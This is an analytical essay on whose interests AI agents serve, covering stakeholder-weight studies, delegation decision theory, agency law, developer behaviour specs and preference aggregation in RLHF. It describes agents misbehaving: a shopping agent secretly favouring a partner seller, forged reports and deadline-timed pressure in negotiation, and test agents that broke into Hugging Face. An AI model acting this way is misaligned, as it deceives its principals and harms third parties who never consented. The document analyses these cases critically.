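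To judge whether a failure is tolerable, we need to score how badly the agent fails each party. We should look at both the worst score and the mean, because either can mislead by itself. Suppose one design leaves one customer at 0.70 and 99 customers at 0.05, and another leaves all 100 at 0.65. A developer who looked only at the worst-off customer would choose the second design, which is far worse for almost everybody. One who looked only at the means, 0.06 and 0.65, would choose the first without learning that it fails one customer badly.

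*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes scoring each affected party by the correlation between what the party wants and what the system pursues, across the situations in which the system acts. The score runs from 1, where the two always move together, to −1, where they move in opposite directions. Averaging the scores can hide a failure, because a customer who scores 1 and another who scores −1 have a mean of 0, the same as two customers whose wishes are unrelated to what the system pursues. The score also depends on which situations the analyst includes. If the analyst tested a recommender only on groceries, the score would not reflect the harm to a customer who regrets her late-night shopping.

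Some measures are designed to reflect both the average score and how equal the scores are. *Fair Agents* (2026), which discusses personalised services that several AI agents run together, describes one that adds the square roots of the parties' scores and squares the total. If two customers' scores for how well a system treats them are 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 2.0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean but give only 1.6. The measure therefore penalises unequal treatment, but a single number doesn't show which customer got 0.1.

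### Power, harm and indifference

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their model leaves out power. The model also treats conflict as symmetric, so the customer and the software obstruct each other equally, although only the software controls what appears on her screen. It also doesn't record how much anyone loses. The customer might waste £5 or £500 with the same weights and probability of conflict, but judging what is tolerable requires considering how severe her loss is and whether she can undo it.

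The geometric mean creates a further problem for third parties. The warehouse software that books lorries at night has no goal concerning the neighbours' sleep, so its weight in that area is 0 and its misalignment with them is also 0, however much they care. Yet indifference is often what third parties have to fear from an agent. An analyst could get a high misalignment score by defining the area as the timing of deliveries, where the software does have a goal. But the result would then depend on how the analyst defines the areas, and Kierans and colleagues say that defining them precisely remains a challenge.

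### The weights that real systems apply

The weights and probabilities in the shop example are illustrative, but for a real system somebody has to measure them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, infers a language model's priorities from its recommendations. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a model can produce after its vendor has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. A company that buys access to the model can change the prompt but can't undo that training.

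To see how training changes the weight a model gives each stakeholder, Park compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. One was the base version, and the other had been trained further to follow instructions and its maker's values. Each version was given eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. For each decision, shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability advocates each made a request, and the model ranked the five requests 50 times. First place earned five points and last place one, and a stakeholder's weight was its share of the points.

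The base version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. Shareholders' share of the points fell from 0.28 to about 0.20, while customers' rose from about 0.21 to 0.27 and employees' also rose. But the rankings became hardly any more even, because the training had mostly replaced one favourite with another. Park added up how far each stakeholder's share was from an equal fifth, and the total fell only from 0.316 to 0.300. The maximum possible under this scoring is 0.4. Ranks don't measure how strong the favouritism is, since first place earns five points whether the preference is narrow or overwhelming.

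Park's other experiment tested how easily a model gives way under pressure. It used 20 dilemmas with two options, one of which fitted the principles that AI vendors publish. For example, a company could keep a supplier with poor but legal working conditions or pay more for a better one. Each dilemma had a plain version and three others that added a few words about demanding shareholders, imminent bankruptcy or competitors who had already taken the other option. Each model answered every version 50 times, for a total of 4,000 answers. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the option that fitted the principles at least half the time in the plain version but less than half the time under pressure.

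| Model | Dilemmas where it started with the vendor's kind of option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base version | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama, after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two commercial models differed most over third parties. Three dilemmas concerned a supplier's workers, long-term contractors without benefits, and suppliers' emissions. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of the nine cases based on these dilemmas and Claude Haiku in one. Neither ever reversed on physical safety or honesty. When facing bankruptcy, GPT-5 mini never recommended paying more for the supplier with better conditions. Park treats rigidity mainly as a problem for the company, which may have good reasons to change course, but it protects the supplier's workers because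 they have no say in what the company writes in the prompt.

Park measures how hard a reversal is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Moving a model from choosing one option 90 per cent of the time to an even split takes 0.51 units, and starting from 99 per cent takes 1.61. The trained Llama fits this pattern, since it reversed on two of the four dilemmas with the lowest thresholds and on none of the nine with the highest.

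Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes beyond the evidence. The experiment used three short prompts and let the models answer only with a letter, so a detailed account of a company's circumstances might well have changed their answers more. The base version's even split may reflect guessing more than neutral values. Park also dropped Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas. Only the two Llama versions ranked stakeholders, so the study gives no stakeholder weights for any commercial model.

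Other experiments suggest that a model weighs values differently in different situations, so one measurement may not hold elsewhere. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) told eight models whom they reported to. Those reporting to a chief executive recommended larger cuts in investment when the executive's bonus was at stake, and the effect was significant in five of the eight. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) compared how 21 models and people allocated tasks. When little was at stake, 17 of the models gave workers' enjoyment more weight than people did. When a lot was at stake, 19 gave more weight to accuracy, and five never let enjoyment override it.

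Models can also show bias in what they write on public questions. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that language models drafted on proposed US regulations with comments that people and organisations had filed. Where a model's comment and a filed comment addressed the same point, the model agreed with labour groups less often than with industry in every comparison. The prompts were straightforward, and more careful prompting might change the results.

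### What workers wanted and what they got

A different approach starts from harm that has already happened and works back to the system's design. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) began with 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to pick out the workplace incidents and match them to a list of 171 tasks, such as gathering legal research. This left 214 incidents, some involving several tasks, for a total of 482 task occurrences.

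They also asked 202 workers who knew these tasks what traits they would want in a system that did them. The workers rated 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, on a five-point scale. GPT-5 then judged from the news reports which traits each system had shown, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. A task occurrence counted as misaligned if GPT-5 judged that the system had shown a trait workers did not want and that the opposite trait would have prevented the incident.

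By this test, 378 of the 482 task occurrences were misaligned, and 179 of the 214 incidents (84 per cent) involved at least one misaligned occurrence. In 59 per cent of the misaligned occurrences, workers wanted a precise system but got a basic one. In law, the most common problem was that the system was too imaginative, typically because it invented court cases.

The 84 per cent is hard to interpret, partly because the study includes only incidents. If most workplace systems that cause no trouble also lack traits that workers want, a mismatch would be a poor predictor of harm. Hindsight may also inflate the figure. Someone who reads a news report about a system's mistake is likely to call the system imprecise, and almost everyone wants precision, so some of the mismatches may reflect little more than the mistake itself.

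The study also relies heavily on labels made by GPT-5. Two researchers checked samples of 100 incidents and agreed closely with its labels. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for whether an incident happened at work, 0.97 for the tasks and 0.90 for the traits. But the 0.85 and 0.97 come from the same incidents the researchers had used to correct the instructions. For tasks and traits, they were reviewing GPT-5's answers instead of labelling the incidents independently, which makes it easier to agree.

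*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) found that the weight a model gives each stakeholder can change with how a case is presented, which is another reason for caution about using models as judges. In one example with five users, a different presentation changed the weights enough to lower the overall score by 0.69 points, with the estimates of each user's satisfaction held fixed. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked GPT-5 for narrower judgements, but they did not report whether rewording the incidents would have changed those judgements.

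The study attributes 293 of the 378 misaligned occurrences to developers, which is 78 per cent, though the paper gives 74. It bases this on a survey of 197 developers in the United States, who rated the same traits as the workers. If the developers preferred the trait that workers did not want, the study treats the failure as a design decision. But these developers may not have worked on any of the systems that failed, so the survey cannot show what the people who built those systems intended.

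The workers in the survey are also often not the people who were harmed. In Amazon's Flex programme, software decided which delivery drivers to dismiss, based mainly on punctuality, and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues classify this as a mismatch with human resources staff, who wanted a system that explained its decisions but were given a fast one. Explanations might have helped the staff spot some unfair dismissals. But the drivers lost their jobs, and the survey did not ask what they wanted from the system.

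## What an agent acting for one person may cost that person and others

What an agent may do to someone depends partly on whether it has a duty to serve that person. A lawyer's job, for example, is to serve her client's wishes, which may require disregarding the other side's. In the simplest case, an agent acts for one person, its principal, who must decide how much misalignment with her own values to accept in exchange for its help.

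People often rely on others whose interests differ from their own. A financial adviser charges fees that his clients would rather not pay, and a doctor spends less time on each patient than the patient would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when it makes sense to rely on an imperfectly aligned AI system. The answer depends on how well the agent is aligned with the principal, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning which problems it can act on and what it can do about them.

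### How much misalignment a principal should accept

One of their examples weighs an agent's accuracy against its alignment. Alice can open a sealed box or leave it shut. The box holds a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8, each equally likely, and if she leaves it shut she gains and loses nothing. Opening it gains her 2 on average, so she always opens it. Her agent, Bob, knows one amount that the box does not contain. If he wanted only what Alice wants, he would open the box unless he had ruled out the 8, since the remaining amounts would then average a loss of 1. Her average gain would rise to 2.33.

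But Bob also has his own stake in the choice. Half the time, he gets a bonus of 4 for opening the box, so he opens it whatever he knows. The other half, he gets a penalty of 3 for opening it, so he opens it only if he has ruled out the loss. Alice then averages 1.92, slightly less than she would get without him. Bob's knowledge raised her average by 0.33, but his stake lowered it by 0.42. If the bonus had been below 1 and the penalty below 1.5, he would have made exactly the choices she wanted, so a smaller misalignment of the same kind would not have harmed her.

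Access can matter more than values or beliefs. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Bob can access two boxes that Alice can't.

| Box | Amounts, equally likely | Average if opened | Opened? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Yes | Both |
| Two | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Yes | Both |
| Three | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| Four | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Yes | Bob |
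| Five | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Yes | Bob |

Suppose one box turns up at a time, and each box within reach is equally likely. By herself, Alice averages 0.67 a box (2.00 from box one, spread over three boxes). With Bob, the average is 1.90 (a total of 9.50 over five boxes), so Alice is better off with him as long as he charges less than 1.23 a box. The fee is itself a misalignment, since he wants it high and she wants it low, but below that limit she still comes out ahead. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent trying to hurt her would be worth having if the worst he could do to her were still better for her than her own best option.

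Whether the fee is worth paying depends on what Alice actually receives. Herrmann and colleagues rank agents by a score that also penalises them for winnings they pass up, such as the 2 or 3 that box three sometimes holds. A fee of 1.40 would leave Alice with 0.50 a box instead of 0.67, even though Bob's lead of 1.46 on that score would make the fee look worthwhile.

A third example in the paper does not support the conclusion drawn from it. The box now holds either a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses Alice $12.50 on average, so she never does. Bob charges $50, rules out one amount, and decides whether to open the box using the square roots of the remaining amounts, counting the root of a loss as negative. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as risk aversion that protects Alice from the large loss, and conclude that she should hire him.

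In the extended version of the paper, Herrmann and colleagues list the 12 equally likely cases. Bob opens the box in six of them, for a total gain of $275. If Alice pays him only when he opens it, his fees total $300 and she loses about $2 per case. If she pays him every time, she loses about $27 per case. Either way, she would do better to leave the box shut and not pay Bob.

Bob's scale causes the trouble because square roots shrink large losses as well as large gains. The $400 loss counts as 20 and the $225 gain as 15. After Bob rules out the $25, the remaining amounts average a loss of $25, but they average a gain on his scale, so he opens the box. An agent who valued money as Alice does would open it only after ruling out the $400 loss. If Alice paid that agent $50 for each box he opened, she would gain about $17 per case, whereas Bob's misalignment makes him not worth his fee in this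 example.

### Delegating some decisions and delegating all of them

In each of these examples Alice hands over one kind of decision. A general-purpose assistant with access to her inbox, bank account and calendar would make many kinds, including some she has not thought of. Herrmann and colleagues ask under what conditions she would do at least as well by handing over every decision she might face.

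Even if Bob shared her values, she would have to trust his estimates completely. Whenever she learned that he expected something to be worth at least a certain amount, she would have to expect it to be worth at least that much too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if his values might differ from hers, she should delegate everything only if he prefers one action to another whenever she would do so after learning exactly what he believes and wants.

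A single disagreement is enough to make it a mistake for Alice to leave every decision to Bob. Suppose that, knowing what Bob believes and wants, Alice would prefer action A and he would prefer action B. She might face a decision between A and B where the choice matters only when Bob has those beliefs and values. Bob would choose B, so she should keep that decision for herself. The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that actions can be combined freely to construct such a decision and that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and values.

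If Alice delegates only some decisions, she can tolerate much more disagreement with the agent. Suppose she thinks rain is as likely as not, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Her agent, Bob, is a timid forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when dry weather is certain. If the ticket costs 55 cents, Alice would refuse it, but Bob buys it only when rain is coming, which gains her 22.5 cents on average. If it costs 90 cents, Bob refuses it even when rain is certain. Alice would buy it in that case if she knew his forecast, but she loses nothing by delegating, because without him she would have refused it too.

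The theorem assumes that both parties consistently maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not, and argue that delegating everything to an opaque and inconsistent system would be even harder to justify. That seems right, since inconsistency gives a principal more chances to disagree with her agent. Inconsistency also makes good results on a few tasks weak evidence that an assistant should control everything.

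### What the principal cannot see

Alice could work out Bob's value because she knew what was in the boxes and how he decided. Users of AI systems know much less. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people overestimated how closely an AI model's choices would resemble human choices. It also models someone who can either delegate a decision for free or spend time and attention studying it. Suppose studying her pension options would take Alice time worth £30, and the AI's choice would leave her £100 worse off than the choice she would make after studying them. If she thinks the difference is only £10, she will delegate and end up £70 worse off than if she had studied the options.

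A principal who doubts her agent's alignment can give it less freedom. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI decide whom to treat, without knowing whether it shares her objective. She can cap the share of people it treats and restrict what it learns about them. A cautious designer delegates only decisions about the people whose outcomes are most uncertain, and adds more predictable cases as she accepts more risk. This is because a well-aligned AI adds little when the right choice is already fairly clear, while a hostile one can still do damage. The best restrictions on information treat benefit and harm differently. The designer might let the AI learn who would benefit from a treatment but not who would be harmed by it, since a hostile system could target those people.

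Restrictions also make an agent less useful, though. As Korinek and Balwit point out in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), successful delegation requires giving the agent enough discretion as well as ensuring enough alignment. If Alice had to approve every box before the agent opened it, she would gain little by delegating.

An agent can also wrong its principal while making her better off. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her shopping agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. If she would have paid $480 by herself, the agent has saved her $30, so using it was rational. But a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything the relationship covers.

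The law is stricter than Alice's calculation because the principal can't see the cheaper offer. If the company had charged an open fee of $25, she would have paid the same total, but she could have compared the fee with a rival's or refused it. Loyalty also spares her from having to foresee and forbid every way an agent might profit at her expense.

Lange applies the same standard to developers whose assistants people come to rely on. A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if that also fails, it must give up the conflicted activity. The shopping company could end its deal with the seller, or keep the staff who negotiate such deals away from the software that ranks offers. Lange notes objections to treating digital platforms in general as fiduciaries, among them that the label could displace stronger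 regulation. He limits his account to extended relationships, so it might not cover a single purchase.

Riedl and Desai also discuss a shopping agent that pays more because its training led it to favour a seller committed to ending animal cruelty. No company profits from this, but the user still pays for values she may not share. The obvious remedy is to show her both offers and explain the difference, and she may well choose the more expensive one.

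### When someone else pays

Carol, who lives nearby, loses 3 whenever Bob opens box four or box five. Those are two of his five boxes, so she loses an average of 1.20 a box. Before any fee, Alice gains 1.23 a box by delegating, so their combined gain is 0.03 a box. Carol never agreed to the delegation. Alice leaves Carol's loss out of her calculation, and would get the same result if Carol lost 30 each time.

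Even the small surplus hides something. Box five gives Alice 5 and costs Carol 3, but box four gives Alice only 2.50 on average and also costs Carol 3. Opening box four therefore destroys value, and Bob does it because he is perfectly aligned with Alice. If she had to compensate Carol in full, she would tell him to leave box four shut. She would then average 0.80 a box with Bob against 0.67 without him, and the highest fee worth paying would fall from 1.23 to 0.13. Most of what made Bob worth hiring was a cost that he passed on to Carol. (Whether compensation would make the loss permissible depends on what could justify it to her.)

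Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on other people, including any harm it does them. Bob has perfect direct alignment but poor social alignment. They argue that direct alignment mainly requires building systems that carry out goals more reliably, whereas social alignment also requires rules and institutions because it involves conflicts between people.

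Agents that are loyal to different people can also leave all of them worse off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* describes two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road for its passenger. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 if they took turns, with one car on each road. If the cars' payoffs match their passengers' preferences, neither car has failed its own passenger, yet both passengers do worse than they could. The paper distinguishes this failure to cooperate from a failure of control, in which a car takes a route that its passenger doesn't want.

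Gabriel and Keeling cover a wider range of cases. They list six ways one party can gain at another's expense, and a shopping agent could illustrate all of them.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | It keeps buying things to meet a target it picked up in training |
| Agent | Society | It floods shops with false orders to meet the same target |
| User | Society | It buys up concert tickets for its user to resell |
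| Developer | User | It chooses the $450 offer over the $425 one |
| Developer | Society | It steers millions of buyers away from shops that refuse to pay its developer |
| Society | User | It refuses a lawful purchase because officials discourage it |

Agency law and Lange's fiduciary duties deal mainly with the fourth row. They do much less for the losers in the third row, where the agent may serve its user faithfully. Lange defines loyalty as a duty not to put a third party's interests above the user's. A developer who followed only that duty might conclude that Bob should open box four.

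The list also barely covers conflicts between users, and Lange leaves open what a developer owes two users when it cannot serve both their interests. Suppose Alice and Carol use the same company's agent, and both want the last ticket. A human agent who acted for both would have a conflict of interest, but a company may do this for millions of people every day. A queue or a lottery might treat the two fairly, but the company would still not be acting with undivided loyalty to either.

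### Why a buyer's agent may bargain but not defraud

If loyalty requires an agent to favour its principal, something else has to limit what it may do to other people. Suppose Peter would sell his van for £8,000 and Alice would pay up to £10,000. Her agent offers £8,500 without mentioning her limit, and Peter accepts. He gets £1,500 less than Alice would have paid, but most people would say that the agent did its job. Suppose instead that the agent sends Peter a forged mechanic's report of a cracked engine, and he sells the van for £7,900. That is fraud, although he gets only £600 less than in the honest deal. So the size of the loss cannot be what separates the two cases.

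One explanation is that Alice can't authorise her agent to do what the law forbids her to do. Riedl and Desai state this limit on a principal's authority and treat it as an exception to the duty of loyalty. The limit settles the case of the forged report, but it doesn't explain why Alice herself may not defraud Peter. It also doesn't help when the law is unclear or doesn't cover the case, which Riedl and Desai accept sometimes happens.

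We also can't rely on the principal's wishes to protect other people. In agency law, an agent's authority includes whatever it reasonably believes the principal has consented to, even if she never said so. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks whether the instruction carries implicit limits. For most users it surely does, since they don't want to be sued or arrested. But a user who would be happy with a successful fraud has no such limits in mind, and his victims are the people who most need protection.

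A better explanation is that Peter can protect himself from hard bargaining by refusing the offer. He knows roughly what his van is worth, he knows that the agent works for the buyer, and he can wait for someone else. The agent may leave Peter's interests to him because he can look after them himself. A forged report takes that ability away, because Peter then agrees to the sale believing that the van's engine is cracked when it is not.

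This explanation also applies to bluffing, which is a harder case. If the agent says that Alice won't go above £8,500, it is lying, but Peter still knows what his van is worth, and sellers expect buyers to bluff about their limits. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers similarly do not ordinarily treat such statements as claims of material fact. But an agent that negotiates with thousands of sellers might do better not to bluff, because they would soon learn to disbelieve everything it said.

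It is less clear how an agent may use private knowledge. Suppose it infers from Peter's posts online that he must pay his rent by Friday, and it holds its offer at £8,000 until Thursday night. Everything it tells him is true and he can still refuse, but refusing could now leave him unable to pay his rent, and the agent chose its timing for that reason. Herrmann and colleagues give sophisticated manipulation as an example of an option that an AI system may have and a person may lack. In their framework, such an option adds to the agent's reach, and so may add to its value for Alice. The more an agent's advantage comes from weakening other people's ability to refuse, the less their agreement justifies the result.

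Riedl and Desai offer a commercial reason for protecting third parties, who would stop dealing with agents they couldn't trust. Suppose one in ten reports from buyers' agents is forged, and each forgery costs the seller £600. Sellers who can't tell which reports are forged will expect to lose an average of £60 a sale, and those who stood to gain less than that will stay out of the market. Honest buyers lose those deals too, so they also have a reason to want the rule against fraud.

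But this reason protects only people whose cooperation the agent needs. Peter can stop selling to agents, but Carol has nothing to withhold. The argument from refusal doesn't justify what happens to her either, because nobody asked her. If it is fair to leave Peter to look after himself because he can refuse, then someone who can't refuse needs more consideration from the agent.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, and nothing OpenAI hoped to learn from the test could have entitled its agents to attack the company.

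### Protecting people who deal with an agent

Agency law gives third parties several protections besides the rule against fraud. If an agent doesn't disclose that it is acting for someone else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. If a principal gives her agent the title and business cards of someone with authority to sign, she may be bound by what it signs, even if she privately told it not to sign. An agent that exceeds its authority can be liable for the third party's losses. These rules put the risk of a bad agent on the principal and the agent.

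Software has no money of its own and lawsuits don't deter it, so the same protections have to work through the people and companies behind it. Desai and Riedl discuss a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a price that the airline did not want to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. This was hard on the airline, as the chatbot's principal, but fair to the customer, who could not check what the chatbot was allowed to promise.

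Getting agents to disclose what they are and whom they represent is harder. Some bots book restaurant tables for their owners to resell. The restaurant doesn't know whom it is dealing with, and it loses the table's takings if nobody buys the booking. Riedl and Desai propose training agents to disclose that they are software and whom they represent. A restaurant could then turn away resellers but still accept an agent booking for a regular customer. Desai and Riedl report that in March 2026 a US court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's website and concealing that use. The preliminary order rested on a law against unauthorised computer access.

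Disclosure helps those who can respond to it, such as Amazon, which can block an agent and sue the company that runs it. Disclosure doesn't help the diner who finds every table taken, or the clinic's patients who lost appointments to a faster assistant. They would need the restaurant or the clinic to act on their behalf, for example by holding back some places from agents.

### What two developers tell their models

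Agency law is written for human agents. For software, the nearest equivalent to a professional code is a developer's document on how its models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then businesses, then users, though this is not a strict ranking. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

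OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version, in which a model follows the platform's instructions first, then those of developers who build on it, then users', and finally a set of default guidelines. Later 2025 versions still rank the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

Riedl and Desai show how such a ranking can conflict with loyalty. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks a company's assistant about a competitor's product, and the assistant declines and offers to describe the company's own. That is acceptable from a seller's assistant. But if a platform offers the same software as the user's personal shopper and secretly tells it to favour certain sellers, the platform is deceiving the user about whom the agent works for. The ranking determines which instruction the agent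 follows, but what the agent owes the user depends on the role in which the company presented it.

Both documents also protect people who are not principals. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. This is close to what Peter could reasonably ask of Alice's agent. The Model Spec relies more on prohibitions that neither developers nor users can lift, including limits on revealing private information about people.

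Specific prohibitions are easier to predict and check but, like the warehouse rule about heavy shelves, they miss harms that nobody foresaw. A general instruction not to harm third parties covers more, but it can't mean that Claude must never leave anyone worse off, since even an honest purchase may disappoint a rival buyer. Claude therefore has to decide which losses count, and the people who bear them can't see how it decides. Carol's loss of 3 might fall outside every specific prohibition. Under the constitution, Claude should still weigh it, and one factor is whether she consented to it. She didn't, which counts against opening the boxes, but the constitution doesn't specify how much her loss should weigh against Alice's gain. Both companies also wrote their rules without asking people in Carol's position, which raises the separate question of whether they had the authority to write them.

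## How the rule for combining values determines who loses

Whether Bob should open box four depends on how Carol's loss of 3 counts against Alice's average gain of 2.50. An agent whose actions affect many people needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their conflicting values into one decision. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same facts, so whoever chooses the rule also decides who loses. Sometimes, though, a designer can arrange things so that nobody loses.

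### Removing the conflict before settling it

Some conflicts exist only because a developer gives everyone the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally common types of user and two possible answers to a question. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. If all users get the same answer, or the same random mix of the two, the average value is 0.5. An assistant that can tell the types apart can give every user the answer they value at 1. Chatbots with user accounts often have some information they could use to do this, such as stored instructions and details from past conversations.

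A designer can also limit what the agent decides, as when the warehouse company stops its software from booking lorries at night. Or the designer can leave the decision to people, as when an assistant sets out the main arguments on a disputed moral question and lets each user reach her own conclusion.

These methods work poorly when a single action affects everyone. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police. The parents want to deal with it themselves, the law calls for a report, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy without breaking the law. Personal settings can't help, since the police either come or don't. Leaving the matter to the parents isn't neutral, because it is the outcome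 they wanted. The manufacturer would also settle the dispute in the family's favour if it stopped the house from detecting drugs.

Personalisation can also satisfy every user while harming other people. *Fair Agents* discusses travel recommendations, where tourists want trips that suit them, hotels want guests, booking platforms want commission, and residents want to avoid overcrowding. Suppose 5,000 visitors each get an itinerary that fits their tastes, and 4,000 of these itineraries include the same small beach on Saturday. The people who live beside the beach would face the crowds, but they couldn't adjust the recommendations because they aren't the ones using the system.

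### Majority, sum and maximin

Suppose the software that routes a town's lorries could move them to a different street. All 100 residents are equally well off now. The move would give 60 of them 1 unit of well-being each, and the other 40 would lose 5 each. Majority rule adopts the change by 60 votes to 40. A rule that maximises total well-being rejects it, because the gains add up to 60 units and the losses to 200. The maximin rule, which chooses the option under which the worst-off person does best, also rejects it, because the worst-off would end up 5 units below where everyone is now.

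With other numbers, the rules divide differently.

| Policy | Majority | Sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain 1, 40 lose 5 | Adopts | Rejects (−140) | Rejects |
| 60 gain 1, 40 lose 1 | Adopts | Adopts (+20) | Rejects |
| 40 gain 5, 60 lose 1 | Rejects | Adopts (+140) | Rejects |
| 40 poor people gain 1, 60 rich people lose 5 | Rejects | Rejects (−260) | Adopts |

In the last row, the poor start with 5 units each and the rich with 20. The poor rise to 6 and the rich fall to 15, but the loss doesn't count under maximin because the rich are still far better off than the poor.

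Majority rule ignores how much each person gains or loses, so people can end up worse off over many decisions even if they take turns winning and losing. Suppose each policy gives 60 of 100 residents a gain of 1 and the other 40 a loss of 5. If chance decided each time who was among the 60, each resident would lose an average of 1.4 per decision (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4). Over many decisions, everyone would end up worse off under policies that most people had voted for. If the same 40 lost every time, the other 60 would gain and those 40 would bear all the losses.

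Maximising the sum requires measuring everybody's gains and losses on a common scale. For the lorries, the decision changes when each loss falls below 1.5, so an analyst who recorded the losses as 1 instead of 5 would adopt the policy. Residents who know this have a reason to exaggerate. Maximin needs to know only how well off people are under each option, but it can block large gains to prevent a tiny loss. If everyone started equal, it would reject a policy that gave 99 people 100 units each and cost one person 1. (The moral case for each rule depends on what could justify the result to the people who lose under it.)

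Liao and colleagues try to avoid counting votes. Each stakeholder supplies arguments, and the software works out which sets of arguments are consistent and can answer every objection. In the smart home, the teenager argues that medical use is not illegal, but this argument fails because the house has detected that he smokes for fun. Two positions remain, with the law in favor of calling the police and the parents and the manufacturer against it.

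If the three voted, the police would not be called. Liao and colleagues instead compare the values behind the two positions, using a ranking that puts legality first. One of their two methods of comparison favours calling the police, and the other ends in a tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the first method would favour not calling them. Arguing eliminates a false claim, which voting can't do, but the rest of the outcome depends on the ranking of values, which Liao and colleagues take as given.

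Designers can also influence a vote by deciding who the voters are. *Fair Agents* proposes representing each stakeholder with at least one AI agent and combining the agents' ranked lists by a voting rule. With one agent each for users, businesses and third parties, third parties have one of the three votes. If the designer gives residents and environmental groups separate agents, third parties have two of the four votes, although nobody's interests have changed.

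### What pooled comparisons lose

Chatbot developers may not realise that they are choosing an aggregation rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard method pools everyone's comparisons and gives each answer a single score.

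Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this pooling amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often, on average, people prefer it to each alternative. They imagined a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If seeing this information makes 80 per cent of users 1 unit worse off and the other 20 per cent 10 units better off, showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 units. But four in five users prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

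The reward model has no record of who made each comparison or how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They proved that if people always choose the answer they value more, no deterministic method is guaranteed to rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons. Pooling does produce that ranking if people's disagreements act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because only one answer matters greatly to a particular group.

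One remedy from Siththaranjan and colleagues is to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judge it by the low end. They tested this on data that compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help). Judging by the low end cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary requests fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This method resembles maximin, since a good score on one standard can't make up for a bad score on another. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

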